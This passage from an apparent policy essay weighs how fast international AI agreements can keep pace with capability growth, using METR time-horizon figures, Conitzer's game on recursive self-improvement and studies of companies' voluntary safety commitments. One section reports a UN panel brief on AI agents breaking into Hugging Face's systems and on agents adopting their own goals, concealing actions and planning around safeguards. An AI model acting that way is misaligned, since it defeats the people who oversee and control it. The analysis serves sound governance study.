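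Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out that signing the treaty is the easy part. Ratification may need a vote in parliament, consultation between ministries and new domestic rules. States also have a political reason to wait, because once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties will start interpreting it and monitoring how states apply it, and over time may settle what the vague parts require. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the treaty in its present state "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but works mainly as a signal of support. The general law of treaties already obliges signatories not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before they ratify, but the text is so broad that it is hard to think of an act that would clearly do so.

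The EU's AI Act has got further, and the European Commission can now use its powers over the developers of general-purpose models. But the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

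The slowest case in the table is the UN's work on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, and agreed on guiding principles in 2019. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding text remained possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

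Some of what people call the pacing problem is disagreement about whether to have a rule at all. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, but slowness alone does not explain the outcome of the Geneva talks. Experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference opened, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), but had left its legal status open. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Since the convention's parties decide by consensus, one objection would have been enough to block it, and faster drafting would not have changed the result. The EU's institutions also chose to postpone, having shown they could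 pass an amendment in well under a year.

### The growth calculation

If a text stays unchanged for *T* months while a measure of capability doubles every *d* months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in that time.

| Interval | *T* in months | Growth if *d* = 7 | Growth if *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new mandate on autonomous weapons | 24 | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| Bletchley to Paris | 36 | 35-fold | 512-fold |
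| A gap as long as the OECD's | 60 | 380-fold | 32,768-fold |

Both values of *d* come from work on one measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success, and Anthropic also gives about four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but METR later corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

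The measured horizons fall between the two columns. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. That is about 270 times as long, or roughly eight doublings in 36 months, one every 4.4 months. The interval happens to match the one between Bletchley and Paris. The true increase could be larger, because 16 hours is a lower bound.

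If negotiators are willing to let capability grow by a factor of *G* before they look at their text again, rearranging the formula gives them *d* × log₂ *G* months. For tenfold growth, this is about 23 months at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one. The gap between Bletchley and Paris was about 15 months, which exceeds the second limit but not the first. The comparison is a little unfair, because governments and companies also produced the Seoul commitments and the New Delhi declaration in between. But those texts had different signatories and subjects, and none of them replaced the Bletchley declaration.

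These factors do not measure danger. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work that a program can usually score, and a model that completes two-day tasks half the time isn't 270 times as dangerous as one that completes tasks of a few minutes. Risk depends on which tasks a model can do, what it has access to and who is using it. A model might go from useless to good at breaking into networks within a single doubling of its time horizon, while some other risk hardly changes over ten doublings. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the measure has reached its limit with the newest models.

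AI systems that speed up AI research would shorten *d* while the text stays unchanged, and the simple formula would then underestimate the growth in capability. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The first *n* doublings then take 4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months. Nearly 22 doublings fit into 36 months, so capability grows almost four million-fold instead of 512-fold. At 40 months the formula gives an infinite result, so the assumption must have failed by then. If each doubling takes 10% *longer* than the last, perhaps because computing power runs short, capability grows only about 106-fold over the same 36 months.

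A small change in the assumption therefore matters more than any change diplomats could make to their timetable. Nobody knows which version of the assumption is closest to the truth. The doubling time seems to have fallen from seven months to about four, but companies were also spending far more on computing power and had found better ways to train models, so the fall is not good evidence that self-improvement has begun to compound. Experiments on self-improving agents have not shown compounding either.

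### Which parts of a text go out of date

The calculation is a problem only for rules that depend on how capable a system is. A principle that people must keep control of AI applies just as well after nine doublings as before. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, found that the Council of Europe's convention is more robust because its principles are flexible and technology-neutral. He expected it to have limited effect because it exempts most private-sector activity. If so, revising it every year would not help much unless a revision removed the exemptions.

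Principles often last because they leave open how they apply to each new technology. International humanitarian law, for example, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. States wrote these rules into a treaty in 1977, and the rules cover autonomous weapons without amendment. But after more than a decade of talks, governments still disagree about what the rules require when the person who switches on a weapon may not know what it will hit, or when.

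Numbers and test methods become outdated much faster. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As developers learn to get the same ability from less computation, dangerous models can fall below a fixed threshold. METR's tests are an even clearer example. METR published an updated set of tasks at the end of January 2026, and by early May it was warning that the set could not reliably measure the best model. If a declaration had named those tasks as its official test, the test would have worked for little more than three months.

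Drafters can deal with AI changing faster than international texts by keeping the principle in the main text and putting the number or test somewhere easier to change. The Bletchley and Paris declarations state principles without numbers, which protects them from becoming obsolete, but they provide no other place for the numbers.

Binding law is usually slower than this, as the table shows, but it doesn't have to be. The early-notification convention that followed Chernobyl took effect six months after the explosion, though the duty it created was fairly modest. The Call for Control came even sooner, about ten weeks after the July 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. Such speed is evidence that governments can respond in time. But the Call was easier to produce quickly because its signatories put off the slow work of negotiating the thresholds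 and the new institution.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to update what governments know, a process separate from changing what they have agreed to do. States promised the panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, the General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025, and it published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to that *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It can also issue short thematic briefs between its main reports.

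The first report came 21 months after the promise, and the first brief came about ten weeks after the event it examined, the Hugging Face breach. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the breach combined, in a real system, the three conditions researchers had long named for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel's first explanation is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its deeper worry is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Safeguards may then fail once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring.

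Two points in the brief could update existing declarations without renegotiation, though no government has to accept either. First, the panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The Paris signatories, who used the term "loss of control" seven weeks later, could adopt that definition in their promised evaluation framework. Second, the panel finds that the challenge for governance is moving from models to agents. Evaluators who read "frontier model" in the Paris text could take this as a reason to test the whole agent, including its tools and access, and not only the model.

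The panel's influence therefore depends on whether governments trust it. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel has not yet shown how it secures its independence. States appoint its members, and its main reports are due on a political calendar it doesn't control. They also object that the panel criticises developers' safety assessments but bases its own claims about capability heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, including the doubling time of task lengths. This second objection is more serious here because the panel is meant to tell governments how fast AI is moving and has few other measurements to use. The September brief is mildly reassuring about the calendar, since the panel chose a subject that arose after its July report and published ten weeks later, though it timed the release for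 the week world leaders met in New York.

The panel's political counterpart is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Fudan University says the panel supplies the evidence and the Dialogue discusses policy. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's *UN*. Over the ten months between sessions, the formula gives 2.7-fold to 5.7-fold growth, which is far more manageable than the figures for Bletchley to Paris.

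Frequent meetings are useful only if the participants can change something. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that at the first session Guterres announced a child-safety pledge, a network and a fund to help countries build up their AI capacity, and an initiative on environmental transparency. These may be worthwhile, but none of them revises a commitment on frontier models, and the Dialogue has no power to amend one. The panel's preliminary report, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, found that dozens of governance instruments already exist but that they are fragmented and rarely measure real-world effectiveness, problems that issuing more texts more often would not fix.

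### Technical annexes and delegated standards

Treaties in other fields often put the details that will change into an annex that is easier to amend. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex that lists the chemicals member states must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the list. Several governments proposed additions that October, the member states agreed in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020 without new ratification. The treaty's general ban on using toxic chemicals as weapons already covered Novichok, so only the list needed updating.

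This is a good model for AI, but it would still be slow. The change took 20 months from proposal to effect, and in that time an AI capability would grow 7-fold to 32-fold. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a faster procedure. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the new limits normally bind every party six months after official notice. States accept being outvoted there because they ratified a treaty that permits it. A declaration could also have an annex, and states would not need to ratify changes to it, but a signatory that disliked a new threshold could ignore it.

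Another method is to delegate the details to a standing body. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. This is probably the closest any existing rule on frontier models comes to keeping pace with them, but it works only because the EU has a legislature that can delegate its powers. For high-risk systems, the EU left much of the technical detail to European standards bodies, where industry experts and others draft by consensus. These bodies moved more slowly than the legislature and did not finish the standards in time, which the Commission gave as a main reason for postponing the duties.

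The Call for Control suggests an institution that would "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", which would avoid fixed dates. The interval between reviews would then shorten automatically as *d* fell. States would meet when a model had changed enough to matter, instead of every three years or whenever a president offered to host a meeting. But they would first have to agree on the thresholds, and then find a test that still works on the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. METR's experience in 2026 suggests that such a test would need replacing about as often as the rules it was meant to help update.

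## Why signatories may not hold back

Even an up-to-date agreement can fail because its signatories have reasons to break it. The usual worry about advanced AI is that every company and country would like everyone to slow down, but that slowing down alone would only let someone else take the lead. In November 2026 Conitzer, who works on game theory, examined this worry using a small two-player game about recursive self-improvement (RSI). In this game, whether a promise can help depends mostly on how much damage each side expects and on whether a second self-improvement process would add to the danger of the first.

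### Conitzer's game

Two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to start RSI or hold back. A player that starts gains 1. Each process also causes expected damage *r* to each player, whoever started it. Because Conitzer sets the gain at 1, *r* is the ratio of this damage to the benefit of starting. At *r* = 3/4, the damage each player expects from one process is three-quarters as large as that benefit. In the tables, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

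If the damages add up, two processes cost each player 2*r*:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| A holds back | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

Starting changes A's payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever B does. A should start if *r* is below 1 and hold back if it is above 1, and the same goes for B. When *r* is below 1/2, both players gain if both start, so they don't need an agreement to hold back. Between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by starting but both end up worse off than if neither had. At *r* = 3/4, for example, a player that starts alone gets 1/4, but if both start, they get −1/2 each. When *r* is above 1, each player holds back even without an agreement.

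The damages might not add up. Perhaps RSI always destroys something that both players depend on, or perhaps it never does, and nobody knows which. A second process would then be no more dangerous than one:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − *r*, 1 − *r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| A holds back | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

If *r* is below 1, both players start and both gain. If *r* is above 1, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which each player does best by copying the other. At *r* = 3/2, two players who hold back get 0 each, two who start get −1/2 each, and a player who holds back alone gets −3/2.

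Conitzer illustrates this with two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one tenant's candles will burn it down as surely as both tenants' would, so if one is lighting candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too. He thinks the tenants would most likely get into this situation by habit, because they had lit tiny, harmless candles for years before shops began selling only large ones. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

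Conitzer suspects the right model lies between the two tables. The middle column below extends his game to a second process that adds half as much damage as the first.

| Outcome | Damages add up | Second process adds half | Damages do not add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain if both start | *r* below 1/2 | *r* below 2/3 | *r* below 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1/2 to 1 | 2/3 to 1 | Never |
| Stag Hunt | Never | 1 to 2 | Above 1 |
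| Each holds back whatever the other does | Above 1 | Above 2 | Never |

In the middle case, the same two players can move from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt just by becoming more worried.

The tables also leave out any loss, damage aside, that a player suffers when the other one succeeds. Anyone who sees AI as a winner-takes-all race would disagree with this. Adding such a loss doesn't change which choice is better for a player, because the player suffers it whichever choice it makes, but it makes the outcome worse when both start. If the loss is as large as the gain from starting, the two cancel out when both players start, and every *r* between 0 and 1 gives a Prisoner's Dilemma in both tables.

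### What a promise changes

Suppose B signs a declaration promising to hold back, and A believes it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, A still does better by starting, and B can work this out before signing. Even sincere promises don't remove this incentive, so something has to change the payoffs. At *r* = 3/4, a penalty of more than 1/4 for starting would be enough. But that is a quarter of the entire benefit of RSI to a player, which could be far more than any fine a regulator has imposed.

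In a Stag Hunt, a believable promise can be enough. When the damages are not additive, A should hold back if it thinks B will do so with a probability greater than 1/*r*. The two sides therefore need less trust in each other when both believe RSI is more dangerous. At *r* = 3/2, A must be more than 67% sure that B will hold back, but if A expects damage ten times as large as the gain, more than 10% is enough.

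Holding back is harder when more companies are involved. Ten companies signed the Paris Declaration, and if one reckless company is enough to cause the damage, each signatory has to be confident that the other nine will hold back. At *r* = 3/2, if the companies decide independently, each would have to believe that every other signatory is about 96% likely to do so. Signatories also need confidence in the developers that did not sign, such as Google and Meta.

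A promise is also less believable if the person making it would gain from lying. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player who has already decided to defect may still want the other to cooperate, in which case its assurances carry no information. This problem does not arise in Conitzer's second table, because a player who starts gets 1 − *r* whatever the other does. It returns if a second process adds some damage or if falling behind leaves a player worse off, and at least one of these seems very likely in practice.

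Finally, the signatories need to know what they are promising. In Conitzer's game, players either press a button or don't, but he notes that reality may have no such sharp moment unless people create one by defining a red line. The Paris text doesn't define one, so a company could keep every promise in it and still start RSI.

### The calls to pace AI

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi reproduced most of the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not specify when anyone should use them to slow down. Fortune (2026) called the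 wording notably careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories may have had the regulatory climate in mind.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a classic Prisoner's Dilemma. The letter doesn't establish this, because holding back alone is also the worst outcome in a Stag Hunt. To tell which game applies, one would have to ask a company whether it would stop if it were certain that all the others had. In a Prisoner's Dilemma it would continue and take the lead, while in a Stag Hunt it would stop too. Companies have an obvious reason to say they would stop, whether or not that is true.

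About six weeks after the petition, Anthropic's chief executive made a more specific proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan has three steps:

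1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with continuing access to its models and staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where coordination would be legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

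Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. This makes sense in either game, since a company gives up little of its lead by admitting evaluators, and they can help convince rivals that it is keeping its word. An actual limit on speed would give up more, and Amodei made that depend on other companies and governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quoted him as saying companies should also set standards voluntarily in the meantime, because laws take time to pass.

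According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Their statements are weak evidence that they would all hold back, because players in a Prisoner's Dilemma prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing and can say so honestly while planning to race.

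Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in front has more to gain from a rule that keeps everyone in their present position. This doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong, but it gives the companies behind Anthropic a reason to want different terms.

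David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, also suspected a scheme to protect established companies. The Straits Times reported his challenge to the labs: if their unreleased models are frightening enough to justify slowing down, they should slow down and stop pretending that they need anyone's permission. His argument works for a company that expects so much damage that holding back is best whatever its rivals do. It doesn't work for a company that would prefer that nobody went ahead but gains nothing by being the only one to hold back. Companies did pause some of their own work in 2026, but a pause of a few weeks gives up much less than forgoing RSI altogether.

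Sacks added that the companies face enormous product liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. This supports his case better. In Conitzer's game, the two players bear all the damage, whereas a real company causes damage mostly to other people, so its own *r* is lower than the public's. Liability raises the company's *r*, and might raise it enough for some companies to hold back unprompted. But a court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and a company can't pay more than it owns.

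In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He also outlined legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complaining that Amodei had not said whether he would want a pause that included all relevant parties.

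Whether signatories want restraint matters, because no agreement can help two players who would both rather race. Amodei could reject a pause on all AI development and still prefer that nobody start full recursive self-improvement (RSI). His proposed speed limit suggests that he does prefer this.

The New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They addressed their request for such pacing directly to AI companies.

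### Washington and Beijing

President Trump appears to think that *r* is small. The day after Amodei's first essay, he told reporters that "negative forces" were warning about things that won't happen, and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details. If the damage is unlikely and the prize is enormous, starting is the right choice whatever China does, and a mutual slowdown would give up the American lead for nothing.

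A disagreement about *r* can be enough to make a declaration fail. Suppose A thinks *r* is 3/2 and B thinks it is 3/4. If the damages do not add up, B will start whatever A does. A expects this and starts too, since it prefers −1/2 to −3/2. B's optimism therefore makes both of them race, even if A would sincerely have kept a promise. If the damages do add up, B still starts, expecting to gain 1/4, while A holds back and by its own estimate loses 3/2.

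In both versions, good evidence about the danger would do more than another promise. The repository of test results and the incident reports in the Paris text could matter even if nobody trusts the other commitments, because they might bring the signatories' estimates of *r* closer together. Governments also have to guess what others believe. Two leaders who both privately put *r* at 3/2 will still race if each thinks the other is an optimist, and a joint public statement that RSI is dangerous could correct that mistake. Trump's remarks make it harder for Beijing to believe that Washington would hold back.

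China's position is harder to determine. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that at the first official talks on AI risk, held in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

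Several experts told the newspaper that China is concentrating on applying AI in industry. Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said the Chinese see "multiple races" where Americans see one. If so, the race to RSI is mainly between American companies, and a single government could end it by passing a law. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks for the State Department, thought China was behind rather than uninterested, and noted that leaders of Chinese labs complain about a shortage of computing power. On that view, China would join the race as soon as it could.

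Amodei's first essay shows how the same proposal can reassure one side and alarm the other. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. The export controls make a slowdown less risky for Americans because they keep the nearest rival behind, but they also mean that China would be agreeing to slow down while remaining in second place.

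A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Both had political reasons to object, but the objection has substance. A limit on the *speed* of AI development preserves the existing gap between countries, while a limit on the *level* of capability lets the country behind catch up to the limit. Each country will probably favour the version that suits it, even if both fully agree about the danger.

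### Repetition and the time needed to detect a breach

Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can sometimes sustain cooperation if they play repeatedly, because a player that cheats in one round can lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Conitzer, whose players choose only once.

Take the payoffs at *r* = 3/4 as what each side receives in every period. If both hold back, each gets 0. A side that cheats gets 1/4 per period for the *L* periods before the other notices. The other then starts too, permanently, and both get −1/2 per period from then on. Let δ be the weight that a player gives to the next period compared with the present one. Cheating doesn't pay if

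(1/4)(1 − δ^*L*) − (1/2)δ^*L* ≤ 0, which simplifies to δ^*L* ≥ 1/3.

In words, a player must value a payoff at the time of detection at least a third as much as one today.

| Periods before detection (*L*) | Minimum δ | Highest tolerable chance per period that the rivalry ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 31% |
| 12 | 0.91 | 9% |

In the last column, δ is the chance that there will be a next period, and players are assumed to be perfectly patient. If periods are monthly and a breach takes a year to detect, restraint fails when players see more than about a 9% chance each month that the contest will be over. Many people in the industry expect decisive changes within a few years, so this condition is hard to meet. Detecting breaches faster would make it easier to meet, even if no one became more patient or more honest.

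For other values of *r* between 1/2 and 1, the condition becomes δ^*L* ≥ (1 − *r*)/*r*. The right-hand side is 2/3 at *r* = 0.6 and 1/9 at *r* = 0.9, so players who expect more damage can tolerate slower detection.

The argument assumes that the victim can still retaliate after it discovers the breach. If cheating gives one side a decisive lead, that side can keep its gains and ignore the response. Suppose the cheater gains such a lead before detection with probability *q*, and then continues to receive only 1/4 per period. Restraint now requires δ^*L* ≥ 1/(3(1 − *q*)). If *q* is above 2/3, no amount of patience is enough, and a larger prize for winning would lower this limit.

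*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper, argues that repeated interaction can't sustain restraint in AI development because the standard theory requires patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions. It cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. A war is a poor test of whether rivals at peace would keep a promise. The three conditions are also sufficient but not necessary for the standard result, and cooperation can survive some departures from them, as the table shows for delayed detection. A more serious problem for restraint is that one party might gain a decisive lead.

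Concern for reputation might deter a breach even if the other side can't retaliate, but it may not be enough. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A leader who breaks a public promise faces "audience costs", meaning damage to their reputation at home and abroad. Patell and Guest doubt that these would be large enough to deter a breach. Other countries can punish a broken promise only if they still have the opportunity afterwards, and American voters may not mind if their government deceives an adversary to the country's benefit. A government's intentions can also change when new people take office, or when it sees a prospect of overwhelming power.

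Voters might care more about a promise to slow AI down. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 Associated Press-NORC poll which found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. A president who broke a pacing agreement would be acting against that preference as well as breaking his word. Voters could punish him for this, but only if they heard about the breach.

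### High compliance and shallow promises

Scholars of international law have long disagreed about how much international commitments affect what states do. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaty commitments most of the time, because governments negotiate texts that suit their interests, following an existing rule saves effort, and officials feel obliged to honour what they have signed. In their view, states usually violate treaties because the wording is ambiguous, because they are unable to do what they promised, or because social and economic changes take time. They therefore favoured clearer rules, better reporting and practical help over sanctions, which are expensive and which states rarely use.

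In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance is high but argued that this is because most agreements require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements give states more to gain by cheating, so they need stronger enforcement. Perfect compliance without any enforcement may just mean that the agreement was shallow.

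Both sides can find support in the treaties on oil pollution from tankers. Early rules limited how much oil crews could discharge at sea, where violations were common and hard to catch. Later rules required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all owners complied, although the tanks were expensive. The rule was clear and compliance was easy to inspect, as the Chayeses would recommend, but ports could also detain ships without the tanks. Downs and his colleagues better explain why owners paid for the tanks, though the Chayeses better explain why inspectors could enforce the rule so easily.

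For AI, the two theories predict similar records on easy promises but different records on hard ones. If the Paris signatories keep easy promises, such as disclosing their models' capabilities and maintaining off-switches, Downs and his colleagues would not be surprised or much encouraged. If some fail to keep them, the Chayeses could reasonably blame phrases such as "where appropriate" or a small company's lack of staff.

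A limit on RSI would require much deeper cooperation, because a company would have to give up what may be its largest competitive advantage. The clearer wording and technical assistance that the Chayeses recommend can't remove the temptation to break such a limit. Their advice would work well in a Stag Hunt, where players break a promise mainly because they misunderstand it or doubt the others. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Downs and his colleagues are probably right that the signatories would need enforcement.

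### When soft law is the better choice

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, 2000) describes a trade-off between binding "hard" law and less binding "soft" law. Soft law is often better when a binding text would be difficult to negotiate, when states are reluctant to give up control over sensitive matters, or when the rules' effects are uncertain. It lets governments with different priorities compromise and learn before they commit further. Hard law is worth these drawbacks when cooperation would bring large benefits but cheating is tempting, harmful to others and difficult to detect.

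A pacing agreement touches national security and nobody knows the value of *r*, which favours soft law. But a signatory could gain a lot from a secret breach, which favours hard law. This conflict is easier to handle if governments separate the tasks. Declarations suit sharing test results, defining what counts as starting RSI and comparing estimates of the danger, because these tasks involve great uncertainty and relatively little temptation to cheat. A declaration is enough for the limit itself only if the signatories are in a Stag Hunt and trust each other sufficiently. Making the limit a treaty obligation would help only if someone could detect a breach and punish it.

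Governments can prepare for either game before they know which one they are in. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend developing verification technology that would let parties that distrust each other make agreements, even though they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They also want no policy to systematically disadvantage more cautious labs and countries. In Conitzer's game, this means protecting a player from the worst payoff, the −*r* it receives for holding back alone.

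Mistaking a Prisoner's Dilemma for a Stag Hunt is more serious than the reverse. If governments rely on a declaration in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a signatory that breaks it gains at the expense of those that kept their word, possibly before anyone notices. If they build verification and penalties for what turns out to be a Stag Hunt, they spend money and time on more assurance than they needed.

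## Whether voluntary commitments have been kept

AI companies have been making safety promises to governments since 2023, long enough for researchers to check whether they kept them. Companies have done best on a promise to mark AI-generated audio and images, and badly on promises to protect their models from theft or let outsiders look for flaws. Several have also weakened the promise that could hurt their business most, to stop if a model became too dangerous.

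Three groups have scored this record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies that signed a set of commitments to the Biden administration. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers safety practices more generally, and only a few of its indicators concern international promises.

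| Study | Sample | Rubric | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies | 30 yes-or-no indicators; public evidence to December 2024 | Mean 53.3%, median 50% | OpenAI, 83.3% | Apple, 13.3% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks | 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power | Median 18% | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
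| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | 37 indicators, graded by seven experts; evidence to June 2026 | Mean 1.27, where a C is 2.0 | Anthropic, 2.66 (C+) | Mistral, 0.33 (F) |

The percentages are not comparable. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic 80% based on whether it had done certain things at all. Stelling and colleagues gave it 34% because they judged its framework against the standards of industries with decades of practice.

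### The White House commitments of 2023

Fifteen companies signed eight commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses before release, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on what their models can do. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own words. A company scored a point only if its public documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

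Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, and its results section gives 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has a zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another. Protection of weights ranks last with either figure, and most of the companies scored zero. Some of them hardly develop models, so the commitment made little sense for them. Others may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

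The highest average score, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. Half of the companies made no such models and got their points automatically, but the other half averaged 83.9%, higher than the average for any other commitment. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the US government, through agreements that let its AI safety institute test their models.

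These scores describe the companies at the end of 2024. Later studies covered different promises, so they can't show whether the same companies have since improved on these eight.

### The Seoul and Hiroshima reports

At Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Of the nine developers in its index, the Future of Life Institute counted seven signatories, five of which had published a framework by June 2026. The two that had not were Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.

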